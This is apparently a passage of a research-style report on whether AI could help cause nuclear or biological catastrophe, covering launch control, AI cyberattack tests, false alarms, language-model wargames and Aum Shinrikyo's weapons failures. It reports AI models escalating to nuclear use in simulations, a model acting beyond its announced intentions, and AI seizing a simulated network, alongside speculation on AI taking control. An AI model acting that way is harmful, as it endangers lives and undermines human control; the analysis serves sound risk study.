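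Williams wants every nuclear-armed state to run fail-safe reviews, which are regular, independent checks for ways someone could use the weapons by accident or without authority. This would not need a treaty. Congress ordered such a review for American forces in the defence act for 2022. Williams thinks these reviews must now drop some old assumptions, for example that a system behaves largely as its designers intended and that testers can fully validate it before use.

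Launch authority probably stays in human hands because leaders want to keep it, not because of the pledges. They have little wish to give away the greatest power they hold, and the puzzled officials in McGuire's story needed little persuading. This interest in keeping control is a stronger barrier than a pledge, and it also applies to countries that have promised nothing.

Leaders who reserve the launch decision for themselves may fear dying before they can give the order. In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. Soviet leaders responded to the same fear by building the Perimeter system. A government that expected an enemy to destroy its leadership within minutes might be tempted to delegate again, and this time it could choose software. The danger of a handover therefore depends more on relations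 between nuclear powers, and on how much warning time they have, than on how capable the available AI is.

### Could an AI take control by force?

AI agents have become much better at breaking into computer networks. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had taken full control of a simulated corporate network in three of ten attempts. The attack had 32 steps, and no model had completed it before. A later version of the model completed it in six of ten attempts.

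The improvement between the two versions, from three successes to six, could be luck, because each had only ten attempts. Three successes are compatible with a true success rate of anything from about 7 to 65 per cent, and six with about 26 to 88 per cent. The more important result is that an AI could finish at all, which luck does not explain.

It does not follow that an AI could do the same to a nuclear command system. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the model paid no penalty for setting off an alarm. This affects how one should read the success rate. If a model succeeds six times in ten and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in three tries is

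1 − (1 − 0.6)³ ≈ 0.94

If an AI fails in a test, the operators start the next attempt. A failure against a guarded system may alert people, who then change the system or look for the intruder, so the attempts are no longer independent and the AI may get only one or two. A success rate of 60 per cent, though impressive in a laboratory, could therefore be poor odds for an AI that must avoid being noticed.

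The target would also be unfamiliar to an AI. Corporate networks connect to the internet and run widely used and discussed software, so a model's training data contains a great deal about them. Knight-Boyle writes that the older American nuclear systems were largely invulnerable to cyberattack because they were not connected to the internet. They were also very old, and the US Air Force kept eight-inch floppy disks in one nuclear communications system until 2019. Few people outside the armed forces have seen such equipment, and an AI could not easily obtain a copy to practise on.

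The most important difference from an office network, which an intruder can control by taking over its machines, is that parts of the launch system are not computers. In the American launch chain, officers still have to check a message against a sealed code and turn their keys, and an AI could not turn the keys itself. Control of some of the computers might let an attacker disrupt communications or corrupt information, which would be dangerous in a crisis, but it would not give the attacker control of the weapons.

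Isolating a system from the internet does not fully protect it. In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a malicious program that had damaged equipment at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant even though the plant had no internet connection. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The case is limited evidence about nuclear launch, because the operation apparently took years of work by governments with intelligence services and human agents. It also aimed to break machines, which is easier than getting an entire chain of people and equipment to accept a false order.

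American systems are also becoming less isolated. The Congressional Budget Office expects the United States to spend $154 billion on sustaining and modernising nuclear command systems from 2025 to 2034, and Knight-Boyle warns that modern replacements will be more exposed to cyberattack than the equipment they replace. US law requires a yearly assessment of how well the systems would withstand such an attack, but the age of the equipment will eventually stop being a barrier to an AI. The need for human action will remain a barrier as long as governments keep people in the launch chain.

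Scharre and Depp report that work on using AI to defend nuclear networks is already under way. Such AI may keep out intruders, including other AIs, but it would monitor the network from inside, so an unreliable system would already be past the outer defences. How much this matters depends on what the software is allowed to do on its own, which is not clear from public sources.

Taking control of American nuclear weapons looks well beyond anything AI systems have demonstrated. This conclusion is less certain for the other eight nuclear-armed countries, because nearly all of the detailed public evidence concerns the United States. That uncertainty matters because an AI that could choose its target would have no reason to choose the best-defended country.

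### A bomb from outside the arsenals

An AI, or a person using one, might instead try to steal or build a weapon. Stealing one means getting past armed guards, and many weapons have locks that keep them from working without a code. Building one requires fissile material, a kind of uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. It doesn't occur naturally in usable form, so countries make it in large industrial plants. Getting this material has always been the main obstacle to building a bomb.

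The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, cost about $2 billion at the time and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. Roughly four-fifths of the money went to the sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made the fissile material. About 4 per cent went to Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bombs.

Knowledge of how to design a bomb has become even easier to obtain since then. In the Nth Country Experiment in the 1960s, the US government asked a few young physicists with no access to nuclear secrets to design a bomb from public sources. Officials judged the resulting paper design credible. An AI that explained nuclear physics perfectly would therefore help with something that was never the main obstacle to building a bomb.

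Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that building nuclear weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and pass on in person. If they are right, a paper design is further from a working bomb than the experiment suggests. In principle, an AI would then have more to help with, but written answers are a poor way to teach this kind of skill.

Even governments have found it hard to make the fissile material for a bomb. Libya had oil money and its own territory, and it bought enrichment equipment on the black market, but it still had no bomb when it gave up its programme in 2003. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway, had wealth and scientifically trained members and looked for uranium in Australia, but it never came close to getting a nuclear weapon.

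Later state programmes were much smaller than the Manhattan Project, but they were still hard to hide. South Africa built six bombs in the 1970s and 1980s with, by most accounts, around a thousand workers. A Soviet satellite spotted its test site in the Kalahari Desert in 1977, and diplomatic pressure stopped the planned test. An Iranian opposition group exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and Western governments exposed a second plant, inside a mountain, in 2009.

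Exposure often failed to stop these programmes. South Africa finished its bombs after its exposure in 1977, and Pakistan and North Korea built theirs while other governments knew about it. But these were sovereign states, and outsiders who wanted to stop them had to consider sanctions or war. An AI or a private group with an enrichment plant would not have that protection, so discovery would be much more likely to end its programme, because the police could simply close the plant.

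The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does much of the monitoring of nuclear material. Countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let the agency check it. Inspectors compare the records with the material on site. They install seals and cameras to detect any movement of material between visits, and they take dust samples that can reveal undeclared activity at a plant.

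Iraq ran a large secret nuclear programme in the 1980s while IAEA inspectors were visiting its declared sites, because they had little right to look anywhere else. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the IAEA drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, and most countries have since accepted it. Inspectors still depend on countries letting them in. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors lost access to them and could not confirm where Iran's highly enriched uranium was. The treaty is also under strain, and its review conference ended in May 2026 without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

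Safeguards are also designed to detect governments diverting their own material, not to prevent theft. Each country is responsible for guarding its own material, and most of the world's highly enriched uranium belongs to the militaries of nuclear-armed states, where IAEA inspectors mostly do not go. The relevant barrier to theft is therefore the quality of the guards, which varies by country. The thefts that governments have disclosed mostly involved small amounts, which is encouraging, but there is no way to count thefts that went unnoticed. Specialists such as John Mueller and Matthew Bunn have given very different estimates of the chance that terrorists could acquire a bomb.

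AI could make some of this easier. It might help a buyer disguise an order or help a state's engineers solve problems faster. The second seems more worrying because a state already has the factories and the people. This changes little for an AI acting alone, which would need to run an industrial programme through human employees for years or find a government willing to do it. That government would presumably want to keep control of the bomb.

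One bomb would also do far less harm than an arsenal. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed perhaps 70,000 to 140,000 people by the end of 1945. An attack on that scale would cause a global catastrophe only if it provoked a war between states with many nuclear weapons.

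## Could an AI mislead the people who can order a nuclear strike?

An AI that could neither launch a missile nor build a bomb might still help start a nuclear war by misleading the people who control the weapons. Launch codes and two-person rules let a crew check that an order is genuine, but not whether the president had good reasons for giving it. If a leader orders a strike because they wrongly believe that missiles are on their way, the crew will still carry it out.

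A leader could receive a false warning that an attack has begun, such as a radar track of missiles that do not exist. A leader could also hold a false belief about what the other side intends, for example that its military exercise is cover for a real attack. Other sensors can often refute a false warning within minutes, but no sensor measures intentions, so a false belief about them can last for months.

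An AI, or a person using one, might deceive leaders deliberately. Cold War strategists worried about a "catalytic" war, in which a third party tricks two nuclear powers into fighting each other. But an AI with no harmful aim could have the same effect by making an error inside a system that officials trust. There is much more evidence about errors than about deliberate deception, because warning systems have produced false alarms for more than sixty years.

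### How people caught earlier false alarms

On 9 November 1979, test data simulating a Soviet attack entered the live system at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, and screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that the pattern matched an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. It also appeared at other military sites, so it did not look like a local fault. Officers checked directly with the radar and satellite stations, none of which had detected a launch. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the warning that there was no attack.

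On 3 June 1980, NORAD's computers again reported a large attack. The number of missiles on the screens kept changing, which made officers suspicious, and the sensors again showed nothing. Kimball (2019) writes that during this alarm a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and told him that 2,200 missiles were coming. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, a National Security Archive collection, links the call to the 1979 alarm instead, and says Brzezinski was about to telephone Carter when he learned the warning was false.

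A military history released by the National Security Archive traces the June alarm to a worn-out 46-cent circuit. Three days later the computers produced almost the same false data, and some bomber crews started their engines, according to the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). The Joint Chiefs of Staff then ordered forces not to move or go on higher alert in response to computer-generated warnings until someone had confirmed the threat.

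The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983, which David Hoffman recounts in *The Dead Hand*. A new satellite system reported five American missile launches, with its highest level of confidence. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he later said he had been far from certain. He thought the United States was unlikely to start a war with only five missiles, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket engines.

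In January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a rocket off Norway that resembled an American submarine-launched missile. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews. Within minutes, the rocket's path showed that it was not heading for Russia. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

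In each case, people had a few minutes to compare the warning with evidence that did not come from the faulty source. Human doubt mattered most in 1983, when Petrov had to decide what to report while the evidence against the alarm was still incomplete.

Accounts differ on how close these alarms came to causing a war. Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, argues from a Senate Armed Services Committee report that the American alarms never nearly caused one. He has a good case, since no president received a recommendation to launch. But Harold Brown, then defence secretary, told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious", according to the National Security Archive. All of these alarms also came in peacetime, so they are weak evidence of how well the same checks would work during a war between nuclear powers.

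### The war scare of 1983

Weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO rehearsed the steps towards nuclear use in an exercise called Able Archer. Soviet intelligence had been collecting signs of a surprise attack since 1981. It asked officers abroad to report suspicious activity, and because Moscow wanted such reports, some officers sent in ones they did not believe. A later American intelligence review found that the KGB also used a computer model with tens of thousands of weighted inputs to compare Soviet and American power. The model showed the Soviet position getting worse.

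This is the nearest historical parallel to an AI adviser that reinforces a false political belief. The software calculated a number from the assumptions of anxious officials, and the result seemed to confirm their fears without any false report of an attack.

The danger also depended on how the Americans responded to Soviet preparations. Leonard Perroots was then head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe. In Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, he recalls that Soviet aircraft had stopped flying for a week before a photograph showed fully armed fighters on alert in East Germany. He advised against raising the American alert in response. The later review concluded that the officers had acted correctly, but by instinct, because nobody had told them how worried the Soviets might be.

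Historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. Simon Miles, for example, doubts that they ever seriously expected an attack. Even if they were as frightened as the review suggested, they did not launch, so a false belief that an attack is coming can persist without leading to a strike. The danger is much greater if a false warning arrives while leaders hold that belief, because they will find the warning easier to believe.

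### Would AI make a false alarm less likely?

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) sets out the case that AI would improve missile warning. American warning systems detect and track possible launches partly automatically, but people still interpret the results. AI could combine satellite and radar data faster, compare a suspected launch with the heat patterns of known missiles, and notice when a sensor is faulty. By 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software to reduce false missile tracks by examining an object's speed, shape and altitude.

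Some of the historical alarms seem to support this case. Software that monitored its own data might well have detected the erratic counts of June 1980. A system that matched radar tracks against notices of planned launches could have resolved the 1995 incident at once. Better comparison of heat patterns might have helped in 1983, provided the designers had included unusual reflections of sunlight in the training data.

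The 1979 alarm was different because its data came from a test designed to look like a real attack. An AI trained to recognise attacks would probably have mistaken it for one. Officers caught the error by asking where the data came from and contacting the sensor sites directly.

A little arithmetic shows why a better warning system still needs people who doubt it. Let *p* be the chance of a real attack on a given day, *d* the chance that the system detects one, and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack. The probability that an alarm is real is then

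*P*(attack | alarm) = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The figures below are purely illustrative and assume that the system detects 99 per cent of attacks.

| Chance of an attack that day | Alarm is real, if false alarms occur 1 day in 1,000 | Alarm is real, if false alarms occur 1 day in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 per cent | 99 per cent |

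Even an alarm from the better system is probably false in calm times, though in a severe crisis it is probably real if the estimates are right. But nobody knows *p*, and leaders who overestimate an enemy's hostility will set it too high. An AI that exaggerated that hostility could therefore make a later false alarm more convincing without tampering with the warning system.

The value of *f* is uncertain too. Engineers can count false alarms in peacetime, but they have no data from a real nuclear attack and very little from a crisis between nuclear powers. A system could have an excellent record and still fail under conditions nobody had tested. Deliberate deception would make such a failure more likely, because the deceiver would choose the conditions.

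AI could also weaken the protection that separate sensors provide. Suppose that satellites and radars each give a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If their errors are independent, both will do so on the same day about once in a million days, or 2,700 years. But if one program interprets the data from both, a fault in it could produce two false alarms at once, which would look like independent confirmation. A safer design would keep at least one route from the sensors to the officers that does not pass through the AI.

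### Trust in machines and the time to doubt them

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's judgement. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in 1999 with students who monitored gauges in a simplified flight simulator. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59 per cent of the problems it failed to flag, while students without one noticed 97 per cent. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the recommendation about 65 per cent of the time.

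Students have less training than missile-warning officers and less at stake, so these percentages may not apply to the officers. But military experience suggests training can make the problem worse. In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust the software.

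Better AI could increase automation bias because it is right so often. An officer who sees several false alarms a year gets regular practice in questioning the system. If AI removed nearly all of them, an officer might serve a whole career without having to question a real false alarm. This is a reason to test staff regularly with convincing errors, not to keep an unreliable system.

Officials also need time to doubt a warning. In October 1979, a radar in Oregon mistook an object in space for a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive. The Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* reports that Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, later told him that the experience made Odom wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

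Missiles would take just as long to arrive, so AI could give leaders more time by finishing the analysis sooner. It is less certain that leaders would use the extra minutes to check the warning. AI could also speed up the crisis itself, as Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative fears. If both sides use it to plan and move their forces faster, neither gains any time to think.

Much of this pressure comes from policy. Records published by the National Security Archive show that US planners considered as early as the 1960s whether to launch missiles on warning, before enemy warheads could destroy them. The option became part of official nuclear policy under Carter and Reagan. A country that was confident its submarines would survive an attack could wait for the first explosion before deciding, and a computer's false alarm would be exposed when no explosion followed. Giving up the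 option to launch on warning would probably protect against misleading AI better than any improvement in the AI itself.

### Predicting an attack before it starts

Governments also want AI to identify preparations for a launch, a task closer to judging intentions. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes growing American interest in "left of launch" operations, which use sabotage, cyberattack or bombing to stop missiles before they leave the ground. A mistaken prediction could lead to an attack on a country that had not planned to attack.

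According to the article, a product from Rhombus Power, a company with a US Air Force contract, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78 per cent) were accurate. This figure does not show how well the product predicts very rare events, such as preparations for a nuclear launch. If a country hardly ever prepares to launch, a system could be right nearly 100 per cent of the time by always predicting that it won't.

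Rhombus also says its analysis helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases only looked like nuclear escalation. The company is describing its own product, but the mechanism is plausible. AI that finds an innocent explanation for frightening evidence would reduce the danger of a false political belief.

AI can also increase the risk of a nuclear strike by providing accurate information. John Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warns that AI that continuously tracked another state's nuclear forces could be destabilising. That state might fear losing its weapons in a first strike and feel pressure to use them early.

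Agahi cites a recent case from conventional war as a warning about acting on AI-supported assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. On 28 February 2026, during the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people. US forces were using AI to help identify targets and had greatly shortened the time targeting took. The warning is as much about the checks as about the AI, since bad intelligence has misled military planners many times without AI.

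### Language models as nuclear leaders

Researchers have begun to test how large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, behave in imaginary crises. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had models run invented countries in a wargame. Most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

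In the best-known recent experiment, Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for 21 games in all.

On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement. Both actions took effect simultaneously, and the side that had escalated further generally gained territory. A large enough lead won the game. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one, and only the side that made the choice knew the change was unintended.

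Press accounts disagree about how often the AI models used nuclear weapons in the simulated crises. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the figure to threats in its headline, but quotes Payne as saying that the models attacked with tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reports that the models launched strikes in 95 per cent of games. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts tactical use at about 75 per cent.

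In Payne's paper, both sides made nuclear threats or preparations in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent), and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in the same number of games. Both figures can be correct because they measure different things. For each player separately, the rates of tactical use were 86 per cent for Claude, 79 for Gemini and 64 for GPT-5.2. The average of these is 76 per cent, which may explain Live Science's figure.

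The true share of games with tactical use may be somewhat below 95 per cent. Payne's category includes every action at or above a certain point on his scale, and two of the actions above that point are threats to attack cities, so a game could count as tactical use even if nobody had fired a weapon.

All-out nuclear war happened three times in the simulated games. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases were accidents in which the simulation escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games, but in all of its games with a deadline.

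The rules explain some of this aggression, because a model gained territory by escalating further than its opponent and suffered nothing comparable to the deaths of millions of people. Some of the instructions also encouraged nuclear use. In the scenario where Gemini chose all-out war, the models were told that the enemy was preparing to attack and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Claude faced the same scenario in another game and began cautiously, noting that the intelligence had significant gaps. Two games are too few to show which model handles doubtful warnings better.

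*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test with far more data. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, with different countries making the decision. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini was the most likely to recommend nuclear use, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

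The contrast with Payne's results suggests that a test's design affects the results at least as much as the model does. Jensen and colleagues gave models a single choice with no territory to win, while Payne ran them through long contests that rewarded escalation. Neither design shows how often an AI would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis.

### From simulated leaders to real advisers

A model playing a president is even weaker evidence of what a president with an AI adviser would do. A real president can consult generals and diplomats, and has a family that might die. Payne says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. As Computer Weekly notes, his study did not test automation bias, which determines how much influence an AI's advice would have. AI can be persuasive in ordinary conversation, but that doesn't show it could persuade a government to start a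 nuclear war.

Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but often went further than it had announced once the conflict turned nuclear. This shows that a model can mislead an opponent in a game that allows bluffing, but not that a model would mislead the government it was advising.

The experiments are more useful as evidence about the quality of the advice. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. For three models, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike made nuclear options more likely. An official who consulted such a model only once might mistake a fairly arbitrary answer for a considered judgement, and a frightened official might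 phrase the question in a way that encouraged a more aggressive reply.

An experiment with experienced officials would teach us more about this route to nuclear war than another tournament between models. It would give all the officials the same ambiguous warning but give only some of them AI advice, which would sometimes be wrong. Researchers could measure whether the advice changed the officials' decisions and whether they still consulted the original evidence.

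### What fail-safe reviews could check

The fail-safe reviews that Williams proposes could include tests of this kind. She argues they should cover AI used in intelligence, targeting and decision support as well as in the launch system, because all of these shape what leaders believe. She also says too few people could do the work, because most AI developers do not understand nuclear operations and many nuclear officials do not understand advanced AI.

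A useful review would trace each warning to its source and check whether apparently separate reports depend on the same software. It would also test whether staff can recognise a wrong assessment in the few minutes they would have. The Joint Chiefs' order of June 1980 is a good precedent because it required confirmation before forces moved and did not depend on engineers preventing every fault.

Such reviews would help most against accidental errors in a country's own systems. They would help less against deliberate deception from outside, and almost not at all against an adversary's AI, which may be feeding false warnings to a leader whom nobody else can reach. A hotline between governments can help with that problem, but only if the leader is willing to believe what the other government says.

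## What has stopped people from killing millions with disease or poison, and does AI change it?

A nuclear bomb needs material that only large industrial plants can make. Disease and poison have no single obstacle of that kind, and governments have worried for decades that a small group could use them to kill thousands or even millions of people. After the cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, several American politicians and scholars predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), a University of Maryland presentation, revisits these forecasts about 25 years later, when the predicted attack had still not happened.

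States have killed far more people with disease and poison than terrorists have. Nazi Germany murdered millions with poison gas, and the Japanese army deliberately spread disease in China during the Second World War. Estimates of the deaths in China range from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand. But the Nazis had already imprisoned their victims, and the Japanese army occupied much of the country it attacked. An attacker without such control faces a much harder task.

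Killing ten times as many people with poison takes roughly ten times the effort, but a contagious disease spreads by itself. If each patient infects *R* others, one case leads to about *R*ⁿ new cases after *n* rounds of infection. With *R* = 2, that is about a thousand new cases after ten rounds and a million after twenty, provided that almost everyone is susceptible and nobody changes their behaviour. A small group could therefore hardly cause a global catastrophe with poison, but in principle it might with a contagious disease.

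### Aum Shinrikyo's wealth and its failures

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews and correspondence with the cult's former leaders, some of whom were on death row. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his team wanted to find out how a terrorist group develops biological and chemical weapons. They withheld some of what they learned so that it would not help anyone do the same.

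Aum had resources that few terrorist groups can match. According to the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), Japanese officials put its assets at about $1 billion. The group had perhaps 40,000 to 60,000 members, most of them in Russia, and a "science ministry" of more than 300 people. The leaders of its weapons work included a physicist, an organic chemist, a doctor and a virologist, all from good Japanese universities.

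Shoko Asahara, the leader of Aum Shinrikyo, had long predicted the end of the world. In 1990 he and 24 followers ran for parliament, and he received 1,783 votes. He took the defeat as a sign that ordinary people were not worth saving, and decided to bring about the end himself.

Aum's biological programme failed completely. In 1990 the cult's members drove trucks around Tokyo and past two American naval bases, spraying what they believed to be a deadly toxin. Nobody seems to have fallen ill or even noticed. One member fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms of poisoning. Aum's chemists had more success. Its two attacks with the nerve agent sarin, in 1994 and 1995, killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). But the 1995 subway attack probably killed fewer people than a conventional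 bombing would have, according to Jonathan Tucker in *Toxic Terror*.

Much of what went wrong stemmed from how the cult was run. According to Danzig and colleagues (second edition, 2012), a small group of leaders did most of the sensitive work themselves. This kept the programme secret but cut them off from people who might have spotted their mistakes. Asahara gave money and authority to followers whose devotion had impressed him, and they were often poor judges of a scientific project. Some exaggerated their progress to please him. The head of biology had trained on viruses but worked mostly on bacteria, which require different skills.

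Even a half-hearted police investigation did a lot of damage to Aum's weapons program. In the autumn of 1990, police arrested three of the group's leaders over a land purchase. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the other leaders thought a raid was coming and dismantled their weapons facilities.

Repeated accidents did not deter the cult's leaders. The need for human cooperation, one of the five barriers, also provided almost no protection. No one in the inner circle openly objected when the cult moved from strangling a dissenter to trying to poison whole districts. Asahara had dissenters isolated or killed, and each crime made the next one easier and gave the participants another reason not to leave.

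Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's research, thinks the cult's biological programme had several separate problems, any one of which would have made it fail. Asahara decided instead that American officials had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

Danzig's team takes Aum's failures as a warning, because the cult kept trying for years and eventually made a chemical weapon that killed people. Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor, told the researchers that the cult would have achieved mass production within a few more years. He was an insider with some scientific training, but Aum's leaders had long overestimated their own progress, so his forecast deserves only modest weight.

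Aum's case is also limited as evidence about the largest catastrophes, because the two biological weapons the group seriously pursued, botulinum toxin and anthrax, do not spread from person to person. If Aum had succeeded, it might have killed thousands of people, but it would not have started a pandemic.

### Why whole governments struggled too

Aum was an eccentric organisation, and a competent one might do better. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley tested this idea by examining the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African government programmes as well as Aum's. She used archives and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists.

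She argues that these programmes rarely lacked information. Living organisms are sensitive to how people handle them and often behave unpredictably, so scientists depend heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi thought essential to building nuclear weapons. A team that has lost its experienced members may have to re-solve problems that the same organisation solved years before.

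Whether such knowledge spreads depends on management. A laboratory accumulates it when people talk freely and stay for many years, and loses it, however much money it spends, when managers keep teams apart, punish bad news or replace staff for political reasons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that biological weapons programmes are slow and expensive and rarely achieve what their sponsors expect.

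The Soviet Union ran the largest of these programmes, with tens of thousands of employees, after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. It had to hide the work from foreign governments and from most of its own scientists. Her chapter on it is titled "failed integration", but the programme failed only by the standard of its own ambitions, since it did produce biological weapons. Iraq had far fewer experienced staff. By the 1991 Gulf War it had filled some bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, but it never used them, and UN inspectors later oversaw the end of the programme.

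Secrecy hinders governments and cults in the same way. In an earlier article of the same name, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that knowledge spreads less freely in a covert programme than in an open one, because managers who fear discovery keep colleagues from talking to each other. Danzig's team reached much the same conclusion about Aum. The two studies are not fully independent, since both cover the cult, but a religious group with a dozen insiders and a superpower with a vast bureaucracy had similar trouble.

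### Few cases, and mostly old ones

The number of past failures is, by itself, weak evidence that future attacks would fail. Bleek counts only two known attempts by anyone other than a government to make and spread biological agents through the air: Aum's and the anthrax letters of 2001. Neither killed thousands of people. If we treat them as two independent trials with no successes, the usual 95 per cent standard allows a true success rate as high as 78 per cent, because two failures in a row would still have about a 5 per cent chance (0.22² ≈ 0.05). Even ten failures out of ten would allow a rate of 26 per cent. The case for expecting such attacks to fail therefore rests mainly on the explanations for the past failures.

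The anthrax letters do not fit those explanations well. The FBI concluded that one man, Bruce Ivins, had sent them. He needed no organisation because he was an expert at a US government laboratory and already had the skill and access. Five people died, but that does not show how many he could have killed, since investigators suspected he wanted to create alarm and revive interest in an anthrax vaccine.

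More recent cases involve chemical weapons. In CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at West Point, the journalist Peter Bergen reviews what jihadist groups achieved after 2001. Al-Qaeda in Iraq added chlorine to its bombs in 2006 and 2007, but the CIA officer who led operations against the network told Bergen that the victims died from the blast. The Islamic State later had about 30,000 fighters and governed more people than live in New York City, yet it never built an effective chemical weapons programme. It operated for years with little police interference, so the risk of arrest was probably not the only barrier.

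Terrorists may also prefer simpler methods. The gunman who attacked a nightclub in Orlando in 2016 killed 49 people, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters did, without any special training. This preference has probably saved many lives, but it would offer less protection if disease became easier to use.

Technology has also changed since Aum's time. In 2011, well before chatbots could answer questions about virology, Danzig warned that smaller chemical equipment and advances in synthetic biology (the design and construction of biological parts) were making it easier for small groups to produce weapons that could kill thousands, Fox News reported.

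### Where AI might help an attacker

AI is most obviously useful for filling gaps in knowledge, but the history above suggests that a lack of knowledge was often not the main problem. A lack of general education wasn't either. Bergen and a colleague studied 79 people behind five major jihadist attacks and found that all the masterminds had university degrees. More than half of the attackers who had been to university had studied science or a technical subject.

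But an AI can do some of what an experienced colleague does and a library cannot, such as looking at a photograph of a failed experiment, suggesting what went wrong and answering the next question. It would also give a small group access to expertise without anyone else joining the conspiracy, whereas Aum's leaders could not consult more experts without trusting more people. If Danzig and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley are right about how much secrecy hinders such groups, this may matter more than the facts an AI supplies.

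AI would help less with bad management. A leader who promotes the devout over the competent might ignore good advice from an AI, as he did from people. Advice also doesn't provide a laboratory or trained workers. Whether an AI could hire people or use robots to do the work is a separate question, and it matters most for an AI acting alone.

It helps to think of an attack as a series of steps, all of which must succeed. If the chances of success are *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, and the steps are independent, then

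*P*(success) = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₖ

If a plan has five steps, each with an even chance of success, all five will succeed about 3 per cent of the time. If AI made one step certain, that would rise only to 6 per cent, but if it raised every step from 50 to 70 per cent, it would rise to 17 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a little help with every step can be more dangerous than perfect help with one, and why testing a single skill is a poor way to estimate the chance that the whole plan succeeds.

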